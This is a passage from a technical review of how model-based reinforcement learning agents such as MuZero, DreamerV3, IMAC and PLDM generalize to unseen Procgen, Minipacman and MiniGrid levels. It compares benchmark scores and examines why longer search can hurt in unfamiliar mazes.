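The blind baselines at this setting are 50 and 35 percent, so PPO scored below the baseline in Heist, while ExpGen scored far above it in both games. The networks in the bottom row were trained with the same PPO algorithm. This strongly supports the explanation that the networks had learned enough to solve most new mazes, provided that something stopped them from acting on that knowledge in the wrong places. It doesn't show that they had learned to work out a route from a maze's layout, because an agent can also find the route by moving through the corridors until it is close to the cheese, without using a model to plan in advance.

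Exploration can also hurt performance where mistakes have serious consequences. With PPO, ExpGen did slightly worse than PPO alone in Leaper, a road-crossing game, and in Plunder, where firing uses up time. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploration would need restraints in settings where one wrong action can be disastrous. Both studies used model-free agents, so applying their results to MuZero is an inference, though a reasonable one. A direct test would be to have MuZero explore when its predictions are unreliable.

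### Against the model-free record

Anand and colleagues presented MuZero's averages as a record for Procgen. They compared them with published scores for three model-free methods, all trained for 200 million frames. PPO scored 0.41 in training and 0.22 on new levels. PLR, which chooses which training levels the agent should replay, scored 0.53 and 0.345. The strongest method, which scored 0.61 and 0.485, combined PLR with UCB-DrAC, which alters the training images and teaches the policy to act the same way despite the changes.

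Plain MuZero scored 0.50 and that last model-free method scored 0.485, a gap smaller than the spread between MuZero's own runs. The model-free method also retained more of its training score, 80 percent compared with MuZero's 69 percent. With extra training losses, MuZero was clearly ahead. It also needed less than a sixth of the frames, but frame counts leave out the computation it uses to run 50 simulations per search and to search its old games again.

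Little of MuZero's lead over PPO can be credited to planning. The Q-learning control, which shares MuZero's network and replay but doesn't plan, scored 0.36 after 30 million frames, well above PPO after 200 million and level with PLR. The network and replay must account for a good part of that, and Cobbe and colleagues had already found that widening PPO's network substantially improved its scores on new levels. The pattern is similar in Dodgeball, a game in which Zisselman and colleagues say all the methods they know of still fail. The best model-free score in their comparison is about 0.15 after normalization. MuZero scored 0.77, on the hard setting, but the Q-learning control scored 0.54, so most of MuZero's advantage over other methods there doesn't come from planning.

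The comparison leaves out two other model-free methods that already existed, PPG and IDAAC. Both train the policy separately from the value estimate, and IDAAC adds a loss that discourages the policy from using features specific to individual levels. Zisselman and colleagues list the methods' scores on new levels for each game. Normalizing these with the standard constants gives averages of about 0.31 for PPO, 0.45 for PPG, 0.50 for IDAAC and 0.58 for the more recent combination of ExpGen with IDAAC. These averages are not directly comparable with MuZero's 0.50 and 0.64 because they come from the easy setting, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps. PPO averages 0.31 in this setting but 0.22 in the one used for the comparison with MuZero, a difference larger than many of the gaps between methods.

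*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) obtained a further gain by changing one layer of the image network that PPO agents commonly use. The modified network averages each final feature map into a single number instead of passing it on position by position, so the agent's choices depend less on where things appear on the screen. The largest modified network scored 17 percent higher on new levels than the largest standard one, with 35 percent fewer parameters. For comparison, reconstruction improved MuZero's held-out score by 14 percent. The gains from averaging were greatest in games where the view does not follow the player.

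These scores are also hard to compare with MuZero's. Trumpp and colleagues used 200 levels at the easy setting and 1,000 at the hard one, and reported an interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. That would remove many of MuZero's worst scores, such as those below the blind baseline in Maze and Heist, which pull down its plain average. To rank the two approaches, someone would have to train MuZero with its extra losses and a current model-free agent on the same 500 hard levels, with networks of similar size.

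## Dreamer on Procgen: strong scores, few held-out tests

Dreamer has Procgen scores too, but they come from a test with no fixed set of training levels. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 separately on each of the 16 games at the hard setting, for 50 million steps per game. Its average normalized score was 66.01 out of 100, or 0.66 on the scale used above for MuZero. The model-free method PPG scored 64.89 after the same number of steps. PPO scored 41.16 in a version its developers had tuned heavily for Procgen, and 42.80 in a version that Hafner and colleagues ran with the same settings on all their benchmarks. DreamerV3 also used the same learning settings here as in Atari and Minecraft, so little of its score comes from tuning for these games.

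### A new level in almost every episode

In this test the generator drew levels from its unlimited range throughout training, so DreamerV3 started almost every episode on a level it had never played. The score therefore measures play on unfamiliar levels after training on a huge variety of them. But without a fixed training set there are no separate training and held-out scores, so we can't calculate a generalization gap or the share of the training score retained on held-out levels. Two agents could both score 0.66 here even if, after training on 500 levels, one would keep that score and the other would score far lower.

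Hafner and colleagues' Minecraft results have the same structure, since every episode takes place in a newly generated world. The agent earns one point for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, the best of three model-free agents, and 5.1 for PPO. The paper's best-known claim is that every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond at some point in training. By the end of training, the agents found a diamond in 0.4 percent of episodes, and this figure is more relevant to how they would perform in a new world.

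The Procgen average also rests on one run per game, while most of the paper's other benchmarks have five, because each Procgen run took so much compute. DreamerV3 trained on each step of experience about 64 times, and a single run took 16 days on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, so one run of all 16 games needed roughly 258 chip-days. DreamerV3 leads PPG by only 1.1 points. If its one run of Heist had ended at PPG's score for that game, its average would have fallen by 3.7 points, putting PPG ahead. Hafner and colleagues claim only that DreamerV3 matches PPG.

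### Heist and Plunder against BigFish and FruitBot

DreamerV3 and PPG have nearly equal averages, but their scores on individual games often differ widely. DreamerV3 scored higher in nine games and PPG in seven. The table shows eight of the games, with normalized scores calculated from the raw ones.

| Game | DreamerV3 | PPG | PPO, shared settings | PPO, tuned for Procgen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
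| Plunder | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Jumper | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| StarPilot | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Maze | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Miner | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| FruitBot | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| BigFish | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

In Heist, DreamerV3 reached the gem in about 85 percent of levels and PPG in 38 percent. In Jumper, DreamerV3 found the carrot in about 92 percent and PPG in 58 percent. Both games give no reward until the agent reaches a distant object. We might expect a model to help here, because the agent can learn from imagined play that the first key is valuable for reaching the gem. But DreamerV3 also outscored PPG in Plunder and StarPilot, which are shooting games with frequent rewards.

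DreamerV3 did worst in BigFish, where the player is a fish that grows by eating smaller fish, and in Miner, where the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders. In FruitBot it scored less than half as much as PPG, which is model-free. MuZero, a quite different model-based agent, also did poorly in FruitBot, scoring far below a model-free Q-learning agent with the same network. Hafner and colleagues do not discuss the cause. One possible cause is that the decoder may blur small objects, such as a fruit or fish, even when it reconstructs most of the screen well. However, DreamerV3 had the highest score in StarPilot, which has small ships and bullets, and this counts against that explanation.

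A score in any single game is weak evidence. The last two columns show PPO with different settings, and although its average barely changed, its score went from 0.03 to 0.61 in Heist and from 0.16 to 0.64 in Maze. The difference between the two PPO versions in Heist is about as large as DreamerV3's lead over PPG. With one run per game, the table can't separate the effect of a world model from the effects of settings and luck. In Maze, where MuZero collapsed on new levels, DreamerV3 found the cheese in 69 percent of levels. That was well above the blind baseline of 40 percent but below the better PPO version's 79 percent, so the world model gave DreamerV3 no visible advantage.

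### Against MuZero on unlimited levels

DreamerV3 can be roughly compared with the MuZero runs that Anand and colleagues did on unlimited levels, also at the hard setting. DreamerV3 scored 0.66 after 50 million frames, while plain MuZero scored 0.68 and MuZero with reconstruction scored 0.93, both after 30 million. The scales match, since normalizing DreamerV3's game scores with the constants that Cobbe and colleagues published for the hard setting gives its average.

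At face value, DreamerV3 needed two-thirds more experience to match plain MuZero and stayed far behind the MuZero version that reconstructs the screen. The gap of 0.27 is large, but both scores come from very few runs. The agents also differ in network size and in how often they reuse old experience. The MuZero scores come from separate test episodes, while DreamerV3's appear to come from training episodes, in which it picks its actions partly at random. This last difference probably matters little, because MuZero's own training and test scores on unlimited levels differed by only 0.03.

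If the gap is real, reconstruction alone can't explain it, because DreamerV3 also reconstructs the screen and depends on doing so. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction loss from shaping the model's internal states, performance on 14 tasks fell much further than when they did the same with the reward and value losses. Unlike DreamerV3, MuZero with reconstruction searches before each move and adds an extra penalty on the worst pixel in each reconstructed image. Either difference could account for its higher score, and nobody has tried adding these features to DreamerV3 on Procgen.

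On Atari the order was reversed. After 200 million frames, DreamerV3's median score was 830 percent of a human player's and plain MuZero's was 693 percent. Hafner and colleagues left MuZero out of their Procgen table. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that MuZero's developers never released an implementation and that its complexity makes it hard to reproduce, which may be why nobody has compared the two agents directly on Procgen.

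### Training on altered dreams

One experiment with a Dreamer-style agent did limit the training levels. In *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024) drew on the overfitted brain hypothesis. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed that dreams help people generalize because they are strange, while dreams that only replayed the day would reinforce what the dreamer already knew. Dreamer's imagined trajectories stay close to real play because the model is trained to imitate it as closely as it can. Franceschelli and Musolesi tested whether distorting these trajectories would help an agent on new levels.

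The agent trained on 200 levels at the easy setting and was tested on the generator's full range. The four games were CoinRun and CaveFlyer, where rewards are sparse, and Chaser and Plunder, where they are frequent. Training had two stages. In the "day" stage, the agent played one million real steps, 4 percent of the usual budget for this setting, and learned a world model and a policy from them. In the "night" stage, the world model stayed fixed and the policy trained on about a million imagined steps.

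The imagined trajectories did not start from real situations, as Dreamer's normally do. The program filled the model's memory and state code with random values, ran the model forward one step so that it produced something closer to a plausible state, and let the agent play on from there for 16 steps. At each step there was a one in 16 chance of an alteration, so the average trajectory contained one. Each version of the agent used one of three alterations:

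- Random swing adds random noise to the model's memory and scrambles the state code. The code consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, and every variable has a 50 percent chance of switching to a random value. The scene changes abruptly, as scenes in dreams do.
- DeepDream borrows a technique for making hallucinatory pictures. The decoder turns the current state into an image, the image goes back through the encoder, and the program adjusts the state in ten small steps so that the encoder's last image-processing layer responds more strongly. This exaggerates whatever visual patterns the layer has learned to detect.
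- Value diversification uses the critic. It changes the state $s$, again in ten steps, to increase $\big(v(s)-v(s_0)\big)^2$, where $v$ is the critic's estimate of future reward and $s_0$ is the state before the alteration. Because of the square, the estimate can move up or down. The aim is to make a goal or a danger suddenly appear or vanish.

The formula for value diversification has zero slope at the starting point, $s=s_0$, so following the slope would leave the state unchanged. The method must rely on some small initial disturbance that the paper does not describe.

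Franceschelli and Musolesi compared the three versions with two controls. One trained on unaltered imagined trajectories from random starting states. The other used the night stage to train further on the day's real experience. They ran each agent five times.

In the two games with sparse rewards, night training on imagined play clearly raised the reward on the full range of levels. Further training on real experience gave only about half as much improvement, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit. The paper reports that the altered dreams beat ordinary imagination only "by a very small margin", and mixing all three alterations didn't help. In Chaser and Plunder, training on any kind of imagined play helped little and sometimes made the agent forget what it had learned during the day.

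The starting point seems to have made the difference. In a separate comparison without alterations, imagination from random states led to better scores on the full range of levels than imagination from states the agent had visited. A plausible reason is that a trajectory from a real state soon runs through one of the 200 training levels, while a random state can combine pieces of several. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, Dreamer's usual practice of starting from stored experience may limit how much imagination helps generalization.

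The experiment does not settle the main comparisons. Franceschelli and Musolesi plot the results as curves without a table of scores, and they give no separate curve for the 200 training levels, so the generalization gap can't be calculated. None of the agents was purely model-free, since even the control that trained on real experience saw the game through the world model's encoder. Unlike DreamerV3, the agents learned their policies with PPO, and in CoinRun and CaveFlyer they received a 10-point penalty for every failed episode, which the standard games do not give. The result is evidence that training in imagination can help on new levels when real experience is scarce and rewards are rare, but it doesn't measure how well DreamerV3 generalizes from 200 levels.

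### Choosing where imagination starts

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, found a similar effect with a different kind of world model, and they did compare it with model-free agents. Their agent, IMAC, trained entirely inside a learned version of the game. To build this version, the team trained a diffusion model on a fixed collection of one million recorded steps per game on 200 levels, played by a mixture of fully trained PPO agents, half-trained ones and random ones. The model predicts the next screen by starting from random noise and removing it in five steps, guided by the last four screens and actions. A second network predicts rewards and the end of the episode.

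The new element was a curriculum, which decides what the agent should practise. Half the time, imagination started from a random recorded screen and ran for a random number of steps. The other half of the time it returned to an earlier starting point, with preference for those with a high score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T}\Big(\delta_i^{+}+w\,\delta_{i+1}^{+}+w^2\,\delta_{i+2}^{+}+\dots\Big)$$

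Here $T$ is the length of the imagined episode, and $\delta_i^{+}$ measures how much better the outcome at step $i$ was than the critic predicted, with worse-than-predicted outcomes counted as zero. Each bracket runs to the end of the episode, and the factor $w$, which is at most 1, gives less weight to steps further in the future. A starting point therefore scores highly when it led to unexpected success, which suggests that the agent is just beginning to learn how to handle it. This is PLR, the method that improved PPO in the comparison with MuZero, applied to imagined episodes instead of real levels.

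The scores below are raw rewards on unseen levels, averaged over three runs. The first column gives the best of six model-free methods that learned from the same recordings.

| Game | Best model-free method | World model, no curriculum | World model with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
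| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

IMAC had the highest score in every game. Güzel and colleagues report that it beat the best model-free method by 17 to 48 percent. They give 35 percent for Maze, but the gain calculated from their table is 25 percent. The 35 percent figure is close to IMAC's gain over behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and was not the best model-free method in that game.

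The middle column is more relevant to whether a world model helps. Without the curriculum, the agent that trained in imagination did about as well as the best model-free method, scoring slightly better in four games, slightly worse in two and the same in one. Nearly all of IMAC's advantage comes from the curriculum, which chooses where imagined training starts. None of the model-free methods had a curriculum, so one of them might have gained as much from choosing which recordings to practise on. But a world model lets the agent return to a promising starting point and try different actions from it, which recordings don't allow.

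IMAC's scores are also low in absolute terms. If the games ran at the easy setting, for which 200 training levels is standard, a policy that can't see the screen scores 5 in CoinRun, 5 in Maze and 3.5 in Heist. On that assumption, IMAC did slightly better than such a policy in CoinRun and Maze, and worse in Heist. It found the cheese in 54 percent of new mazes and the gem in 29 percent of new Heist levels, close to PPO's 56 and 24 percent in Zisselman and colleagues' tests. That is respectable for an agent that learned without playing the real game, although the recordings it learned from included play by fully trained PPO agents. The main results don't include scores on the 200 training levels, so again we can't tell how much of its skill the agent lost on new levels.

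### No standard test of DreamerV3 or Dreamer 4

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a run of an unmodified DreamerV3, or of its successor Dreamer 4, on Procgen with a limited set of training levels. Anand and colleagues measured how much of its training score MuZero keeps on held-out levels, but that question is still open for Dreamer.

The held-out test is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), a model-free paper, trains on the first 200 levels and tests on the rest. Running the test on DreamerV3 would also take a manageable amount of compute. At the rate Hafner and colleagues report, the usual 25 million steps at the easy setting would take about eight days on one chip for each game, or about 130 chip-days for the whole suite, half of what their published run took.

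Recent work on world models has mostly measured things other than how well agents play unseen levels. *CLAW* (2026) uses three Procgen games, Climber, Jumper and Ninja, and trains its model on 500 videos of random play from each. The test is to find actions that lead from one screen to another that random play reached 15 steps later. An agent could do this well without finishing a level.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which presents Dreamer 4, includes a test of generalization in Minecraft. The model trained on videos from different parts of the game, but only those from the Overworld, the ordinary landscape where players begin, had labels showing the player's actions. In the other parts, its predictions of what an action would do were 76 percent as accurate as those of a model trained with all the labels on one measure of image quality, and 80 percent as accurate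 on another. This is good evidence that a world model can apply much of what it learns about the controls to scenery where it has never seen them labelled, but the test scored the predicted images, not an agent's play in those places.

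## Does searching longer help MuZero in mazes it has not seen?

Anand and colleagues never turned off or extended MuZero's search on new Procgen levels, so its lead over Q-learning there may have come entirely from training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated the search MuZero does when acting from the other uses of its model, then varied the amount of search in mazes the agent had never seen.

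### Three uses of search

MuZero uses search to compute its training targets and to choose its moves during both training and testing. The moves it makes during training determine which situations it learns from.

Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks: the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, Minipacman (a small grid version of Ms. Pacman), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

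| Variant | Training targets | Moves in training | Moves at test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step ahead | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7 |
| Learn | Full search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5 |
| Data | One step ahead | Full search | Policy network | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy network | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100 |

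Most of the benefit of search comes during training. An agent that trained with search and then acted without it kept about 90 percent of full MuZero's score in the median task. Only two tasks depended heavily on search at test time. Without it, the score fell to 56 percent in Go and 33 percent in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up and balance a double pendulum.

The Minipacman agents in this comparison trained on an unlimited supply of randomly generated mazes, so they were already playing mostly new mazes during training. After this varied training, they scored 97 without search at test time, and searching before each move added only about 3 points.

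The search didn't need to be deep during training either. Even in Sokoban and Go, agents learned reasonably good policies from searches that looked only two steps ahead. In Minipacman, deeper searches during training produced worse policies.

### More simulations in new mazes

Search should help an agent more when it has trained on only a few mazes, because its policy network is less likely to choose good moves in a new one. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then evaluated it on two kinds of maze.

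The generator for the training and held-out mazes carves out corridors, removes some remaining walls at random to make the maze easier to get around, and adds a random number of ghosts. The shifted test used Minipacman's standard maze, which its designers laid out by hand to resemble Ms. Pacman and which always starts with one ghost. Both kinds of maze are 15×19 cells with four pills, and Pac-Man, the ghosts and the pills start in random places.

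Raw scores on the two tests are not comparable. Agents trained on the standard maze averaged about 499 points there, while agents trained on an unlimited supply of generated mazes averaged about 320 on generated mazes. The researchers therefore divided each test score by the score of agents trained directly on that kind of maze.

MuZero was trained with 10 simulations per move, then tested with up to 3,125 without further training. On both kinds of maze, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. Over the whole range, more search tended to go with lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.54 for both kinds of maze (−1 would mean that every increase in search lowered the score).

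The team then repeated the test, replacing MuZero's learned dynamics with a perfect model, the game's own simulator, but keeping the learned policy and value networks. Extra search now helped, with rank correlations of 0.25 on held-out mazes and 0.33 on the standard maze, and it helped most when the agent had trained on few mazes. Scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. This shows that errors in the learned model were a large part of the problem.

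But even with the simulator, which gave the exact result of each move, searching longer could not make up for training on too few mazes. Scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the same kind of maze. Within the ranges tested, the number of training mazes explained about three times as much of the variation in scores as the number of simulations did.

The experiment covers one game, and every agent in the maze tests had trained with full MuZero. It therefore shows how much searching at test time helps, but it can't show whether MuZero's training produces a policy that generalizes better than a model-free agent's.

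### Why a longer search can choose a worse move

Errors in a learned model compound because each prediction is the input to the next. Suppose the model has a 95 percent chance at each step of putting Pac-Man and the ghosts in the right cells, and never recovers from a mistake. The chance that an imagined sequence is still correct after $k$ steps is $0.95^k$, which is 77 percent after 5 steps and 36 percent after 20. If the accuracy per step falls to 90 percent in an unfamiliar maze, these figures become 59 and 12 percent. A larger search tree reaches further ahead, so more of its branches end in situations that would never occur.

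In Minipacman, some of this error is unavoidable because the ghosts move partly at random and MuZero's dynamics network predicts only one next state for each action.

A perfect simulator removes the learned model's errors but not the value network's. Minipacman has five possible actions, so examining every sequence of up to five moves would take 3,905 simulations, more than the largest budget in the experiment. Search therefore almost always has to stop before the outcome is clear and rely on the value network's estimate of how good the final position is. In a new maze, the network has to evaluate positions unlike those it trained on. The learned model makes this worse because it may also predict the position incorrectly.

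Extra simulations can turn a good decision into a bad one, as an invented example shows. The agent is at a fork, and its policy network gives the correct corridor a probability of 0.9 and a dead end 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the value network correctly rates the first corridor at 0.5 but overrates the dead end at 0.7. Under MuZero's selection rule, if an untried corridor starts with a value of 0, the first 31 simulations all go down the correct corridor. The 32nd tries the dead end and returns the inflated value, so later simulations increasingly go there. After 50 simulations, the correct corridor still leads by 32 visits to 18. After 625, more than three-quarters of the visits have gone to the dead end. MuZero picks its move in proportion to these visits, so it would do better to stop after 10 simulations.

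When MuZero searches longer, its decision depends less on the policy network and more on the model and the value estimates. Whether this helps in a new maze depends on whether the policy network is less reliable there than the model and value estimates. If the policy network were wrong and the value network right, a longer search would correct the mistake.

Hamrick and colleagues found direct evidence of bad value estimates when they replaced MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy network and picked the action with the highest estimated return. Performance fell sharply with any amount of this search, even with a perfect simulator and on unchanged levels. In Sokoban, a search of five simulations, one for each action, did far worse than following the policy network without search. The value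 network apparently made large errors about actions the agent rarely took. MuZero's usual search avoids many of these errors because the policy network makes it less likely to try those actions.

MuZero's search can sometimes tolerate compounding errors because it averages the estimates from many positions. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, the board game Gomoku and three Atari games, with a decoder that turned its hidden states back into pictures. In the Atari games, the pictures became much less accurate once the model had run for more than five steps, the length of the sequences it trained on. In Go and Gomoku, some of the search's estimates were too high and others too low, so their average was much more accurate than a single estimate. In Pong, the errors all tended in the same direction, so averaging did not reduce them.

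Searching longer, with more simulations, improved play in both board games and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search used thousands of simulations.

Guei and colleagues compared the model's errors in situations from the end of training with its errors in situations from the beginning, which the finished agent rarely encountered. The errors were generally larger in the less familiar situations, though they did not test unseen levels. An agent that misreads a new maze is also likely to repeat the same mistake in many branches of its search, and averaging over those branches can't remove it.

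### Accurate mainly for the agent's own moves

Search is most useful when it finds a better move than the policy would have chosen. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model is accurate enough for this. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. For a given sequence of $h$ actions, they measured the difference between the discounted reward that the game really gave and the reward that the model predicted:

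$$\text{error}=\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

Here $r$ is the real reward and $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. The error leaves out the value network, so it measures only the model.

The model was very accurate over one or two steps of the agent's own play, but its errors grew over longer sequences. He and colleagues then tested the model on every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole. Its errors tended to be larger on sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to strengthen during training, possibly because the agent's play became less varied and gave the model fewer examples of unlikely sequences.

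They also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies, and the estimates had large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. If a model's estimates don't rank a better policy higher, searching longer with that model won't find the policy.

To see how this affects planning, the team replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model and removed the policy network's guidance. This unguided search worked when it used the real game as its model. With the learned model, it did much worse in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy network guided the search again, planning with the learned model improved on the policy network's own play in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the real game did. In Breakout it brought no improvement. The policy network's guidance evidently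 saves time and also keeps the search among actions whose results the model can predict.

These results come from the environments where the agents had trained. The limitation should matter more in an unseen maze. If the policy network favours a wrong turn there, search has to find the right one, but the model is least reliable for actions the policy rarely chooses. He et al. suspect that much of MuZero's success comes from the model improving what its networks learn, and that planning adds relatively little. The Procgen results are consistent with this, since training a model to predict five steps ahead improved a Q-learning agent that never searched.

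Hamrick and colleagues limit their findings to MuZero's value-equivalent model and suggest that a model trained to reconstruct observations might generalize better. When they added reconstruction to MuZero in five tasks, the model became slightly more accurate, but search contributed about as much to training and acting as before. They did not test this version on unseen mazes. Reconstruction helped MuZero keep more of its score on new Procgen levels, so it might also help MuZero benefit from longer searches on unseen levels, but no one appears to have published that experiment.

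### The same maze turned on its side

*Equivariant MuZero* (Deac, Weber and Papamakarios, 2023) tested MuZero on training mazes rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. These are a very simple kind of new maze, because a person who knew the original could reuse the route with the directions changed. The paper also tested the agents on the original mazes with new starting positions, and on entirely different mazes.

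The agents trained on five mazes in Minipacman and on 500 in Procgen's Chaser. In Minipacman, standard MuZero's score dropped substantially on both different mazes and rotated versions of the training mazes. Its model had evidently not learned that moving down in a maze is the same as moving left once the maze is rotated 90 degrees clockwise. Search could not correct this because it relied on networks that processed the rotated maze as if it were a new one.

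The team's solution was to build the symmetry into the networks. A network $f$ is equivariant to a rotation $R$ if

$$f(Rx)=R\,f(x)$$

so that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. The encoder processes all four rotations of the maze with the same weights and stores the results as four parts of the hidden state. Rotating the maze only changes the order of these parts. The reward and value networks add the four parts together, so their estimates don't change at all.

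Deac and colleagues prove that if MuZero's networks are equivariant, rotating the maze also rotates the moves MuZero chooses. The proof has to cover the search as well as the networks, because the search chooses the moves. Before the first simulation, all visit counts and returns are zero, so the searches in the original and rotated mazes start out equivalent. If they are equivalent after some number of simulations, the selection rule picks corresponding actions in both, the model returns the same rewards and values, and the updated counts still match. By induction, the searches remain equivalent, provided that MuZero breaks ties between equally good actions at random.

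In Minipacman, the equivariant agent scored as well on rotated mazes as on the originals, as expected from the proof. It also largely kept its performance on the different mazes, which the proof does not cover. Most of the benefit depended on the encoder. Replacing it with a standard one reduced the agent's performance to that of standard MuZero. In Chaser, an agent with an equivariant model and a standard policy network also outperformed standard MuZero.

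In Minipacman, the advantage of building in the symmetry shrank when all the agents trained on at least 20 times as many mazes, so the symmetry was mainly a substitute for variety in training. The designer also has to know in advance which changes leave the game essentially the same, and the guarantee covers only those changes.

### A planner that does work on new layouts

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, found that searching with a learned model was useful on new levels, although the results with MuZero might suggest otherwise. They tested a planner called PLDM, which has no policy or value network, so it makes every decision by planning at the moment of acting.

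PLDM learns from recordings without rewards. An encoder turns each screen into a compact code, and a predictor learns how actions change the code. At test time the planner receives a picture of the goal and looks for a sequence of actions that minimizes

$$\text{cost}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert z_{\text{goal}}-\hat z_t\rVert$$

where $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the code of the goal picture, $\hat z_t$ is the predicted code after $t$ actions, and $H$ is how far the plan looks ahead. It carries out the first action and then plans again from the new screen, so errors late in a plan have less effect on what it does.

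PLDM and five model-free methods learned from recordings of a ball moving at random through 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes seen from above, and were then tested on unseen layouts. Only PLDM succeeded reliably, and it did so even after training on just five layouts. It kept its lead as the test layouts became less like the training ones. All five model-free methods reached a 100 percent success rate when training and testing used one fixed maze, so they were able to learn the task.

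PLDM's advantage in the mazes was specifically in handling new layouts. In a separate task with two rooms, a fixed layout and plenty of good recordings, it did worse than the model-free methods, reaching the goal in 80 percent of attempts compared with their 86 to 100 percent.

Several differences from MuZero could explain this success. The random recordings contain many kinds of movement, so PLDM's model is less prone to the weakness He and colleagues found in MuZero, whose accuracy was tied to its policy's preferred actions. PLDM also doesn't depend on a value network trained on old mazes, although its measure of distance to the goal could cause similar errors. The task is simpler than Minipacman because the ball moves predictably, there are no ghosts, and the planner is given the goal's exact appearance. Sobal and colleagues did not compare PLDM with MuZero, so their experiment doesn't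 establish which difference matters most. They caution that the results may not carry over to more complex environments, and PLDM took about 100 times as long to evaluate as the model-free methods.

Distant goals remain a problem for this kind of planner. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained PLDM on 25 maze layouts and tested it on 20 new ones, alongside a version that can set subgoals by also planning on a coarser timescale. Both versions beat the model-free methods on the new layouts, but ordinary PLDM fell further behind the version with subgoals as the distance to the goal increased.

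## Planning agents in MiniGrid: harder grids and impossible subgoals

Experiments with PLDM showed that planning can work on unseen layouts, and that subgoals help when the target is far away. A research group at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, reached similar conclusions by testing its own planning agents on small grids full of lava. The group also found that a planner using subgoals sometimes picks one that the agent can never reach.

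The experiments use MiniGrid, a toolkit for building simple worlds out of square cells. In *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave the agent a view of a whole 8×8 grid and three actions: turn left, turn right and step forward. The agent starts on the left or right edge, the goal is somewhere on the opposite edge, and lava cells are scattered in between. Reaching the goal earns one point, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no points.

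A difficulty setting controls the probability that a cell between the two edges contains lava. In training this probability is always 0.35, and each episode uses a new grid. The test grids are rotated so that the agent has to cross from top to bottom or from bottom to top, with a lava probability of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. Even the test grids at 0.35 fall outside the training distribution, because training grids never have the start and goal at the top and bottom. The rules of movement and the effect of lava stay the same.

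### Planning with a few objects at a time

Most agents encode what they see as a single block of numbers. This agent keeps a set of 64 objects, one for each cell, with 24 numbers for a cell's contents and 8 for its position. Its world model predicts the result of an action in three stages:

1. Eight learned queries, which depend on the action, score every object for relevance. Only the objects with the highest scores count.
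2. A network predicts how the selected information will change, what reward will follow and whether the episode will end.
3. The model writes the predicted changes back into the full set of objects.

The selection step is the "bottleneck". For a query $q$, and a vector $k_i$ that the network computes from object $i$, the weight of the object is

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j\in T}\exp(q\cdot k_j)}\ \text{ if } i\in T,\qquad w_i=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

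where $T$ contains the few objects with the highest scores. When the agent considers stepping forward, for example, the selection includes the cell in front of it. Lava on the far side of the grid has no influence on the prediction, so an unfamiliar arrangement of it should do no harm. The "consciousness" in the paper's title refers to a theory that people's conscious attention handles only a few things at a time in a similar way.

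The agent learns to predict the value of each action, the encoded next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. It never reconstructs the grid. Its loss for predicting the encoded next state resembles the self-predictive loss that helped MuZero on Procgen.

Before each move, the agent imagines up to five steps in a search tree and takes the first action on the path with the highest estimated return. Zhao and colleagues compared this agent with a version without the bottleneck and with a model-free version, which keeps the encoder and value estimates but has no world model. They trained each agent 20 times.

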